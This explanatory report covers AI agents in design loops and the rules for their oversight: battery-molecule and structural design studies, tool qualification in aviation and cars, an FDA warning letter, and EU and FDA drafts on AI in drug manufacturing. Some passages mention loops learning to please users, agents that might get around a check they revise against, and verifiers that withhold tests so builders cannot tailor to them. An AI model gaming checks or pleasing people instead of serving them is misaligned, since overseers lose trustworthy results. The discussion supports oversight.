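Three people walked a course of level ground, ramps and stairs twice with the full system. The average final rating rose from 5.15 on the first lap to 5.67 on the second. The loop satisfied 15% of requests at the first attempt on the first lap and 56% on the second. These percentages are consistent with two of 13 requests and five of nine, so chance could account for much of the rise. The wearers were also learning what to ask for. Wagh excluded two other participants because the software had mistranscribed their speech and the bandit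 had learned from the errors.

One wearer asked for later help, disliked the result and rated it 1. The bandit learned that the wearer disliked that delay, although Wagh attributes the bad rating to a mistaken request. Timing requests are easy to get wrong because strides repeat, so help that comes late for one stride comes early for the next. All three wearers said or suggested that it was hard to know what to ask for. The bandit also learns one fixed preference per situation, but the wearers' preferences changed between sessions. Learning only from recent ratings would help with changing preferences, but it wouldn't stop a loop from learning to please users instead of serving them.

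### A molecule that failed in the laboratory

Flow batteries store energy in liquids that a pump moves through a cell. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026) had an agent design a molecule for the liquid on the negative side. Microsoft first called the agent CLIO and now calls it Discovery. The main aim was a more negative reduction potential (the voltage at which the molecule takes up electrons), which raises the battery's voltage. The molecule also had to dissolve well, be easy to make and release the electrons again.

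The agent worked through 17 candidates in three rounds without human input. Software evaluated them, using two models that predict the potential and the solubility, and tools that estimate how hard a molecule is to make. Chemists then made one of the molecules the agent recommended, which carries a phosphonate group to help it dissolve. After laboratory tests, the agent proposed a second version with a sulfonate group.

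| | Known molecule | Phosphonate design | Sulfonate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted potential | −1.60 V | −2.04 V | −2.00 V |
| Measured potential | −0.762 V | −0.895 V | −0.854 V |
| Solubility in alkali (millimoles per litre) | 500 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Ratio of peak currents (ideally 1) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The phosphonate design improved the potential by 130 millivolts, but it gave its electrons back in two stages, a sign of poor reversibility. None of the agent's predictors covered this. The researchers ran three separate analyses with the agent, which produced three possible explanations. Hydroxide from the alkaline solution might attack the charged molecule, the molecule might rearrange itself, or its phosphonate group might pair with potassium ions.

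The chemists ran the three tests that the agent ranked highest. The two stages stayed about equally large when the chemists changed the speed of the voltage sweep by a factor of up to 50, which is evidence against a slow chemical reaction. They also stayed about equally large when the concentration of the alkali changed tenfold, which is evidence against hydroxide. Replacing potassium with sodium or lithium changed the ratio between the stages, as the ion-pairing explanation predicts, but rearrangement remained possible. The agent recommended sulfonate because it should bind potassium less strongly.

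The sulfonate design kept 92 millivolts of the improvement and, at low concentration, gave its electrons back in one stage. A second stage appeared at a higher concentration, perhaps because the molecules clump together. The sulfonate design is more reversible than the phosphonate design by the ratio of peak currents, which doubled, but that ratio counts only the nearer of the two stages. It is less reversible by the ratio of total charge, which is 0.84 for the sulfonate design and 0.92 for the phosphonate design. Both are about nine times less soluble than the known molecule, a loss that the researchers' instructions allowed.

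### Recognising that a tool has failed

At first, the agent used its predictor's values for potentials as they stood during the design rounds. It then compared the predicted value for the starting molecule, −2.0 V, with a measured value for similar molecules given in its instructions, +0.7 V. The agent classed the 2.7 V gap as too large, and from then on it used the predictor only to rank similar molecules and left the predicted potential out of the filter for new candidates.

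Later measurements proved the agent right, since the predictions in the table are off by 0.8 to 1.1 V. But this was partly luck, because the instructions lacked a minus sign and the real gap was about 1.3 V. Comparing a tool's output with an independent measurement is a good way to catch a failure, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

The same agent also missed an error in a two-step recipe that a planning tool proposed for the phosphonate design. The recipe started from the wrong core molecule, but the agent criticised its by-products and didn't object to the core. The actual synthesis took five steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agent can assess its tools but doesn't do so consistently.

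*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that sets up a Bayesian optimisation run, lets the optimiser choose the experiments, and steps in only when the results need interpretation or the plan needs revision. One run aimed for a contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface, of 65° ± 1°. The agent found and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and the angle went from 71.4° to 67.8°, still outside the target. In another run, the agent raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), an LLM chose every experiment itself as it mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum. It needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, but the evidence comes from only six runs in all.

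A narrower safeguard is to let the agent reject a result but not invent one. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), conventional software calculates a property of each sample from the light that passes through it. The agent can accept the value, adjust the calculation within set bounds or report no value. The software failed on 20 of 203 samples. The agent recovered values for 16 of these and reported no value for the other four. It also accepted all 183 values that the software produced, so the test covers visible failures but can't show whether the agent would notice a plausible wrong value.

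Outside checks can help with those. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent ranked chemicals for making a dye and marked some experiments as failed. Its ranking matched one from a fixed script, and chemists confirmed the failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that even a valid measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. It also notes that in January 2026 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials, corrected its claims about which materials were new and what it had made.

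### Error, drift and tests that use up the sample

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, but it doesn't remove bias, which pushes every measurement the same way. For example, the solubility of the phosphonate battery molecule was 57.9 millimoles per litre by one method and 85 to 95 by another. The two battery designs are about equally soluble according to the first method, but the phosphonate design is about twice as soluble according to the second. Repeating either method wouldn't settle which is right.

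Drift is a bias that changes over time. In a 170-hour battery test, the sulfonate design lost 0.54% of its capacity per day, but the tank also lost two millilitres of liquid, so the apparatus changed during the test. Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign that the molecule had broken down. A laboratory can detect drift by measuring an unchanged reference sample at regular intervals. Without one, a loop may attribute a change in the equipment to a new design. People's responses can drift too, and they could retry a familiar setting from time to time as a check.

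Some tests are also irreversible. A stent stays expanded afterward, and a long battery test ages the liquid. The chemists obtained 60 milligrams of the phosphonate design and 118 milligrams of the sulfonate design, and each battery test took 170 to 310 hours. A wearer remembers the previous setting and may judge the next one against it. A mistake in such a test wastes a sample or a participant's time, as well as one evaluation from the budget.

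### How many repeats a gain needs

Suppose that single measurements of a design scatter around its true score with standard deviation σ, and that a new design is truly better than the old one by δ. The loop measures each design n times and compares the averages. To detect the gain 80% of the time, while raising a false alarm in only 5% of cases where the designs are equal, it needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

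The simulated user tests of Niwa and colleagues provide realistic noise levels. Scores ranged from −1 to 1. A careful test took 20 seconds and added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, while a quick test took 3 seconds and added up to 0.25. If the noise is spread evenly, its standard deviation σ is the maximum divided by √3, which is 0.029 for the careful test and 0.144 for the quick one.

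| True gain | Careful tests per design | Quick tests per design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 131 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed to confirm it. Quick tests take longer than careful ones to confirm a small improvement. For a gain of 0.05, testing both designs takes four minutes with careful tests and 13 with quick ones. Quick tests are still useful early on, when the differences between designs are large.

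The same formula shows how little a small trial with people can establish. The average exoskeleton rating rose by 0.52 points between laps. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a rise of that size takes about 59 ratings per lap, but the trial had roughly 13 in one lap and 9 in the other.

Large effects can be detected with far less testing. Two battery tests of the sulfonate design under nearly the same conditions gave capacity losses of 0.41% and 0.37% per day, compared with a published 0.74% for the known molecule in similar cells. That gap is about nine times the difference between the two tests, so random error is unlikely to explain it, although differences between the two laboratories could contribute.

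The formula assumes that somebody chose the two designs before measuring them. A loop instead picks the design that scored best, and some of that score is luck. If 20 designs are equally good and the loop measures each once, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. With 36,000 designs, the bias grows to about four standard deviations. OpenAI reports a loop of that size, in which GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins. The remedy is to measure the winner again and estimate the gain from the new measurements only.

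## The case for automatic checks and the case for human approval

When a loop finishes, a person or software has to decide whether to build its best design. Supporters of automatic checks would leave that decision to software. Supporters of human approval want a competent person, with the authority to refuse, to approve each consequential step, such as setting the requirements, making the first sample and releasing the product.

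### The argument for automatic checks

Whether a bracket holds its load doesn't depend on who drew it. If the finished design undergoes a strict check that the agent can't influence, it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at it, even if some of its reasoning was wrong.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes this argument for software. He wants LLMs to write a mathematical proof alongside each program, showing that the program always meets its formal specification. It "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. People could then stop reading the generated code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

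Physical designs rarely allow a check as strong as a proof. A proof covers every input a program could receive, while a finite-element simulation estimates how a part behaves under the loads someone chose. The simulation can still be far more reliable than the LLM, which is enough for the argument for automatic checks to apply.

### A loop that has to satisfy a building code

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* shows how much a check can add. The researchers set 44 design problems and ran the LLM DeepSeek V4 ten times on each. After each proposal, a simulation calculates stresses and deflections, and a code checker compares them with the limits in Chinese building standards. If the design fails, the loop sends the LLM a list of violations, along with the size and direction of the changes needed, for up to ten rounds.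 Once a design passes, the LLM may propose three variants, and the software keeps the one with the best overall score for safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability.

Without this feedback, a single prompt, one agent with tools, and a team of five agents each met the code in 56.8% of runs, so adding agents made no difference. With the feedback, the five agents met the code in 98.6% of runs.

| Structure | Problems | Met the code without feedback | Met the code with feedback |
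|---|---|---|---|
| Beam on two supports | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Beam on several supports | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame of beams and columns | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

The overall figures depend on this mix of problems, so they don't estimate how often an LLM breaks building codes in ordinary work. The repair step clearly matters, because removing it on nine of the problems cut the share of compliant runs from 100% to 71%. The share stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five problems. They take this as a sign that compliance comes from the checker and not from the LLM, but both models solved all five problems every time, so the test can't reveal much of a difference between them.

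The feedback also reduced the average design's material volume by 5.8%, from 1.423 to 1.341 cubic metres. The smallest safety factor in each design, which measures how far the structure is from its nearest limit, fell on average from 10.35 to 6.72. A factor of 1 would be just enough to pass. The researchers infer that, without feedback, the LLM met the code by making parts much larger than necessary.

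About six of the 440 runs with feedback failed, all of them on frames. The loop could not fix these designs because the fault lay in the frame's layout, and it could change only the sizes of the members. The software marked the designs as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to the engineer.

Building codes also include limits that a single designer might forget. This checker allows a cantilever to bend by at most 1/200 of its length, which is 2.5 mm for the 0.5 m aluminium beam. The loop that designed that beam had no deflection limit, and its winning design sags by 13.5 mm, so the checker would have rejected it.

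However, the 98.6% success rate is the share of runs that passed the same checker that guides the loop. The researchers left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. They tested the simulation on ten standard problems, and its results were within 3% of those from known formulas or a separate program. Those tests support the calculations but can't show that the list of rules is complete. The researchers want a qualified engineer to make the final judgement and remain responsible for the design.

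### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

Safety standards for aircraft and cars already apply part of this reasoning to software tools. In aviation, tool qualification means showing that developers can rely on a tool when they seek approval for a particular aircraft system. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools. In its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-330 as one way to qualify tools but doesn't require it.

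According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification only if it replaces, shortens or automates a step that the standard requires, and if nobody verifies its output. A compiler, for example, could introduce an error into aircraft software, but it usually needs no qualification because developers test the compiled software.

The amount of work depends on what the tool could do wrong. The strictest level has 76 objectives and applies, for instance, to a program that generates source code for the most critical aircraft software when nobody reviews that code. The lowest level has 14 objectives and covers most tools, including many that only check software. These checking tools may miss an error but can't introduce one, and their users don't have to document how the makers developed them.

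*Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) concludes that a code generator needs no qualification, even for the most critical software, if a second tool qualified at the lowest level checks it. Such a rule would make it much easier to use an LLM agent as the generator, since a company that rents an LLM could hardly document how the developer built it.

This works only if the check is independent. Pothon explains that the two tools can't share code libraries, because one faulty library could produce the same error in both. The arrangement also receives less credit than a qualified generator would. Developers can't reduce their other testing, and the checking tool may not cover everything, such as the program's worst-case running time. This is Pothon's own analysis, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software couldn't agree on a paper about using paired tools.

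ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the same idea to rate software tools. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, the rating depends on whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely the development process is to prevent or detect that error.

| Could an error affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
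|---|---|---|---|
| No | any | 1 | not required |
| Yes | high | 1 | not required |
| Yes | medium | 2 | required |
| Yes | lower | 3 | required |

A company can add checks to its process instead of qualifying a tool. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that one company used to develop car software. Eleven needed qualification at first, but only one did after the company added checks, many as simple as inspecting a log of the compiler's settings. The analysis took about two days per tool. Most of the researchers worked for the firm that makes the analysis software, so they had an interest in a good result.

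Both standards show that regulators and engineers in two cautious industries accept an unqualified tool when an independent check covers all of its relevant output. Human review can be part of that check, so the standards don't remove people from the process. Neither standard governs the design of a stent or a roof truss.

### What automatic checks assume

The argument assumes that the requirements are complete, but the requirements for the sagging beam were incomplete. Kleppmann recognises this problem and expects that the hard part will become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

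It also assumes the checker is sound, meaning it never passes a design that breaks a requirement. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for car software whose rule checks look for known patterns in the code. Its developers count a pass only as conformance to those patterns, not as compliance with the coding standards. They also let engineers run the checks themselves, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check".

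The checker may also need qualification. *ESBMC* (2026) describes this problem for a research tool that searches programs for errors. Before anyone could use it for certified aircraft software without checking its results separately, the developers would have to document its intended behaviour and limits, test it, and control which version people use. They might have to repeat this work for every release that changes the tool's capabilities. The same could apply to a simulation program that is the only check on an agent's designs.

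### The argument for human approval

Supporters can argue for human approval even if software calculates better than people, because a competent reviewer can ask whether the requirements fit the purpose and reject a design that meets all of them. The reviewer also takes responsibility for the decision, which software can't do. Approval is only meaningful if the reviewer knows enough to recognise a bad design and has the authority to stop it, even if that delays a product.

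The FDA applied this view in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April. Purolea, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected it over three days in October 2025.

The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which contain the instructions for making each batch. The company had not checked that these documents were accurate and met the rules. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect the product.

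The company had also distributed its drugs without the process validation that another regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires. Process validation means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs that meet their specifications. When the investigators pointed out the omission, the owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent, in the words of the FDA's letter to her, "never told you it was required".

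Purolea stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. The FDA therefore still allows the company to use AI. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes the use of AI.

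AI was only one of many problems at Purolea. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released drugs without testing them for microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates without verifying that they were reliable, and failed to review batch records before release. The FDA identified no specific error in the AI-written documents and reported no injuries, so it is unclear from this case how much harm the agents caused. The warning letter was the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

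The missing process validation at Purolea is the same kind of failure as the beam's missing deflection limit, although Purolea's agents wrote documents and didn't run a design loop. Software that checked the company's work only against the agents' documents would probably have missed it too. A person would have needed to know the regulations to notice it. The owner could have read and signed every page without seeing that anything was missing. The case therefore supports review by someone competent, but gives little support to a rule that only requires a signature.

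### Qualifying a person for one system and one use

It is hard to say who is competent to review an agent's work. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that certifying people in AI generally is a mistake. He proposes qualifying each person for a specific task on a specific version of a system. Drapeau is a consultant who advises drug manufacturers on qualifying their staff, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

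His model is the aseptic process simulation, a test of sterile drug production. Operators carry out the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, so that any contaminating microbes will grow. The test can fail because of the room, the equipment or an operator's technique, so it qualifies the people and the process together, and a pass for one production line provides no evidence about another.

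Drapeau would define each use narrowly. Finding and summarising earlier reports of manufacturing problems is one use, and working out a problem's cause from them is another, even with the same LLM and records. The company first has to show that the system can do the task, because a good reviewer can't make up for an unsuitable system. The reviewer then has to meet criteria set in advance. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can detect an altered fact, an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, or a system that has gone beyond its intended use.

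A similar test for engineers could mix sound designs with faulty ones, such as a beam that meets every written limit but bends too far for its purpose. An engineer who passed could approve beams from that agent, but would need another test before approving stents.

The company has to reassess the qualification if the person's role, the system, its version or its use changes. This could take a lot of work. If five reviewers each use two systems for three tasks, they need 30 qualifications, and a material update to one system means reassessing 15 of them. The company also has to know about the update, and Drapeau points out that an LLM's provider may change the model, or the instructions and safety software around it, without the company being able to tell.

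Drapeau also concedes that his scheme leaves a difficult problem unsolved. A reviewer sees a finished output, often without a reliable account of how the system produced it, and people tend to trust automated results too readily. He argues from analogy and reports no trial of the scheme, so it is unknown whether reviewers who find planted errors in a test also find real ones at work.

### Objections from each side

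Supporters of automatic checks object that human approval can be a formality. Nobody can see from a drawing whether the stress in a crown is too high, so the reviewer has to rely on the same simulation as the software. Agents also produce too much for people to review. No one could study each of the 36,000 mixtures in OpenAI's protein experiment, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) notes that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. If reviewers miss many errors, their approval adds delay and a false sense of safety.

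Supporters of human approval object that software checks only what someone thought to include, and that an agent revising against the same check over many rounds may find a way around it. Drapeau adds that models can share the work, but a person must sign off on it.

The two sides disagree only about whether a person must also approve a finished design that has passed every check. Kleppmann leaves the specification to people, perhaps with help from AI, and supporters of human approval have no reason to refuse automatic tests. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes this division of labour as the traditional one in safety-critical software, where engineers write the specification and tools verify the program. Its developers regard the results as evidence towards certification, which also requires someone to validate the requirements and review the whole safety case.

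### An arrangement both sides could accept

Sion and April propose a procedure for software that gives both people and automatic checks a fixed place:

1. Before the agent builds anything, a person approves a list of what the product must do, what evidence will show it, and which questions are still open. Sion and April call this a Verification Contract.
2. A separate verifier, which can be another LLM, writes tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the program.
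3. The verifier then studies the program and adds tests aimed at its weak points. It may report faults but not repair them.
4. The agent that built the program receives examples of what went wrong, but never the tests themselves, so it can't tailor the program to them.
5. A report lists what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what it could not check. A person decides whether to release the product.

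Sion and April tested the verification steps on three small programs, each with ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each program five times and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs were correct, so the researchers compared the tests instead. They used 46 versions of the programs, each with one deliberate fault, and measured how many faults each set of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught, on average |
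|---|---|
| The agent that built the program | 85.1% |
| A separate verifier using the same LLM | 95.4% |
| A separate verifier using GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

Starting fresh helped even with the same LLM. The builder had often handled a subtle case correctly without writing a test for it, so its tests wouldn't fail if a later change broke that case. The whole gain came from two of the three programs. Using another company's LLM, GPT-5.5, brought no improvement over the builder's own tests, but with only one such LLM to compare, this may just mean GPT-5.5 was worse at this task.

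The experiment also shows that software can block correct programs when it alone decides on release. If release had required every test to pass, the separate verifier using the same LLM would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Much of this came from an error in the researchers' test software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed and counted them as failures. The researchers discovered the error because the builder agent had rejected the resulting complaints. With the error fixed, the tests would still have blocked eight correct programs. A person who could see which tests the builder disputed, and why, might have cleared these programs quickly.

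But no people took part in the experiment, and the verifiers worked directly from the specification, without an approved contract. The experiment therefore didn't test the steps that matter most to supporters of human approval. No faulty program reached the release stage, so the experiment also can't show how often the procedure would stop one.

Some evidence suggests that the first step needs a person. When verifiers wrote tests before seeing the program, they raised at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs. None asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, although Sion and April had used that question as an example of what a contract should leave open. An LLM can help find gaps in the requirements, but the people who will use the product may still have to point out the important ones.

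For a design loop, the one change to this procedure would be to keep the loop's own evaluator visible to the agent, which can't improve a design without detailed feedback. The verifier can still hold back a second set of checks, such as other loads, a fuller simulation or a physical test. The stent study shows why this is useful. A fuller simulation outside the loop confirmed that one of the agent's designs was better than the original, but put the gain at only 14%.

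Loops that adjust a product while people use it leave no time for a person to approve every change. Someone could instead approve a range of settings in advance, and software could check that each new setting stays within it. For the office heating controller, the range might include a minimum and maximum temperature and a limit on how much the agent may change in a week. A person would have to approve any setting outside the range before the agent could apply it.

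## The case for repeatable systems and the case for evidence matched to risk

If a company tests an agent in March and the agent behaves differently in June, the March results no longer describe the system in use. Supporters of repeatable systems would therefore base regulated decisions only on frozen, deterministic systems, which keep behaving as they did in the test. Supporters of evidence matched to risk would also accept systems that vary or change, as long as the company gathers more evidence where an error could do more harm. Medicines regulators have drafted rules that follow the first approach in Europe and the second in the United States.

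### Europe's draft rules for AI in manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine makers follow to ensure the quality of every batch. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft published in July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's GMP guidelines. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from Europe and elsewhere. Drapeau points out that companies outside the EU must also meet EU manufacturing rules if they export there.

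The draft covers AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that accepts or rejects filled vials would qualify. The model must have learned its task from data, must not adapt during use, and must be deterministic. Models that adapt or give varying outputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft applies the same wording to generative AI and LLMs by name. For less critical work, a company may use an LLM if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output suits the purpose.

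Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting, explained the exclusion at a conference in December 2025. According to McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, he said that LLMs state false information confidently and that their training leads them to answer even when they don't know. These are objections to unreliable answers, which are a separate problem from varying answers because a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time.

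The draft is also hard to apply to a closed design loop. An LLM's parameters are usually frozen, which is all the glossary requires of a static model. But the main text defines static models as models that don't adapt their performance by taking in new data during use. A design agent takes in new data every round, through its session history. So does Bayesian optimisation, which refits its statistical model after every test. On a strict reading, the draft would keep both out of critical uses while production is running, even if software made every answer repeatable.

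### Why a vendor's LLM could hardly comply

If the drafters dropped the exclusion, a company that rents an LLM would still struggle with the remaining requirements. Drapeau picks out four.

**Test data.** The test cases should represent every kind of input, including rare ones, and must not be in the model's training data. Staff who have seen them should stay out of the training, or work on it only alongside a colleague who hasn't. But LLM developers train on vast collections of text that their customers can't inspect. A company can't show that its own records, or near copies of them, weren't in that text, so a good test result might reflect memory. The draft partly solves this by allowing companies to collect test data after training has finished. Measurements of a tablet first made after training ended can't be in the training data. The company would need to know when training ended, though,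 and might need new test cases for every new version.

During testing, the system should record which features of the input led to each decision, and someone should review whether those features were relevant. For the camera system, a heat map could show whether it rejected a vial because of a crack or a reflection. An LLM can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. With a design loop, engineers can instead change the feedback and see whether the next design changes in response. The shuffled-results test did this for the stent agent, although it left some of the agent's changes unexplained.

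**Confidence scores.** The system should log how confident the model is in each prediction, and the company should consider having it answer "undecided" when confidence is very low. This can work well for a classifier whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. An LLM's internal probabilities concern which word comes next, so a fluent falsehood can have a high probability. Companies could ask the agent for explicit forecasts and score those. ISPE (2025), the response of an international society for pharmaceutical engineers, suggests several measures for generative models, including the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

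Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Suppose eight of ten designs pass a test. An agent that gave each design a 99% chance of passing gets a Brier score of 0.196, while one that gave each an 80% chance gets 0.160 (lower is better). A reviewer can use the score to detect overconfidence on average, but not to tell which of the ten forecasts to distrust.

**Change control.** The company should document every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, decide whether to retest, and be able to detect unauthorised changes. Drapeau also warns, when discussing reviewer qualification, that a vendor can alter an LLM without its customers noticing. A company could avoid this by controlling the version itself, running an open-weight LLM, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. It still couldn't inspect the training data.

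The system must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is difficult for any kind of model, and Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured how often their own staff make mistakes.

Freezing a model does not protect against using it in the wrong place. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a drug company's tool for rating manufacturing problems by risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it looked for familiar words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and consistently rated every problem as low or medium risk, including some that were high risk. Draft Annex 22 tells companies to define the range of inputs, test subgroups such as individual sites, and watch for inputs outside that range. Those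 requirements would have helped here, and they would be just as useful for a system whose output varies.

### A loop that sets process parameters

Annex 22 concerns manufacturing, so it covers an agent that controls the production of medicines but not one that proposes molecules or tries out tablet recipes in a development laboratory. If an agent looks for the best temperature and time for drying the granules that a factory presses into tablets, how the draft annex would treat it depends on when the agent runs and what it hands over.

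| Arrangement | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The agent picks new settings after every commercial batch | Excluded, because an LLM directly affects product quality |
| The agent finds settings during development, and the company then fixes them | Outside the draft, because no AI model runs in production |
| The company trains a small, fixed model on the agent's results, and that model sets the temperature from the measured moisture | Permitted if the model is deterministic and meets the other requirements |
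| The agent only suggests the order in which to make batches | Permitted if this doesn't directly affect quality and qualified staff check the suggestions |

Fixing the settings after development is the simplest arrangement, and it may keep most of the benefit. The company still has to validate the process as usual, but it doesn't have to explain how the agent found the settings. However, it can no longer adjust them when, for example, a delivery of raw material is damper than usual. The small fixed model restores some of that ability, but it needs a full set of tests.

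### The FDA's seven steps

Supporters of evidence matched to risk point out that drug makers already control many things that vary. Drapeau gives the example of tests that measure a drug's strength by its effect on living cells. The results differ from run to run, so companies measure the variation and set limits on it. People vary even more, and companies train them, monitor them and hold them responsible for their decisions.

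The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies this approach to AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under its nonbinding draft recommendations, a company shows that a model is credible for one stated use, and the amount of evidence depends on the risk of that use. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, as well as internal tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

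The FDA's examples don't include a design agent, so this example is hypothetical. An agent is developing a blood-pressure tablet that should release its drug evenly over 12 hours. The agent chooses how much release-slowing polymer to include and how hard to press the tablet, and it predicts the release with a reduced model. A tablet that released the whole dose at once could make a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously.

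**Step 1** is to define the question, which here is whether the chosen tablet releases the drug within set limits. If the agent only suggests recipes and the company submits only laboratory results, the agent may not be producing regulatory evidence. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure about this to ask early.

**Step 2** is to define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and the other evidence that will help answer the question. The company might also test tablets from every batch in the laboratory. Or it might sell the tablet in five strengths, test two and rely on the agent's predictions for the other three.

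**Step 3** is to assess the risk, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. The first two rows of the table are the FDA's examples.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | high | high | high |
| A model checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | low | high | medium |
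| The agent designs the tablet, and a laboratory tests every batch | low | high | medium |
| The agent's predictions replace laboratory tests for three strengths | high | high | high |

The FDA rates consequence without regard to how the company uses the model, so both uses of the tablet agent have the same consequence. Adding independent evidence lowers the risk by reducing the model's influence.

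**Step 4** is to plan how to establish the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, the data behind it, its training and its evaluation. The FDA may request very little of this for a low-risk model and all of it for a high-risk one. Some items would cause the same trouble as the European draft. For example, the company should specify a pre-trained model's pre-training data, which few customers of an LLM vendor could do. But here a gap is something to discuss with the FDA and doesn't automatically exclude the model.

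The two drafts also differ on outputs that vary between runs. The FDA suggests measuring uncertainty with repeatability studies, so the company could run the tablet loop ten times and report how much the final recipes differ. If a person works with the model, the FDA recommends testing the two together.

The FDA doesn't prescribe a number of tests. Simple statistics give an idea of how the number grows as the standard gets stricter. Suppose the company makes n of the agent's tablets, measures their release and finds that every prediction was right. To be 95% confident that no more than a share p of all predictions are wrong, it needs

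n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

That is 29 tablets for a share of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The company might accept 29 if a laboratory tests every batch anyway, and want 299 if the predictions will replace tests. The calculation assumes the test recipes are a random sample of those the agent will propose in use. It also assumes the agent stays the same, so if the vendor changes the LLM, the count may have to start again. Evidence matched to risk therefore depends on some of the stability that supporters of repeatable systems want.

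In **step 5**, the company carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. In **step 6**, it writes a report on the results and any departures from the plan, which it either submits or keeps ready for an inspection, depending on the case.

**Step 7** is to decide whether the model is good enough for its stated use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, improve the model with more data, add controls, choose another type of model, or change or abandon the stated use. For example, if the agent predicts release well except in tablets with a lot of polymer, the company could use it only for tablets with less polymer or test the high-polymer tablets in the laboratory.

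A company that keeps using a model in production should also monitor its performance, more closely where the risk is higher. The FDA expects some models to change themselves during use and tells companies to plan for this. A company can propose in its application how it will handle particular changes and learn which ones it may make without asking first.

The method's weak point is the risk rating, which is a judgement the company drafts itself. The company has an interest in a low rating, although the FDA can dispute it. A low influence rating is justified only if the other evidence would expose the model's mistakes. In the vial example, measuring a sample from each batch would soon reveal a camera system that misjudges every vial, but probably not one that misjudges one vial in ten thousand.

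### Agreeing on changes before they happen

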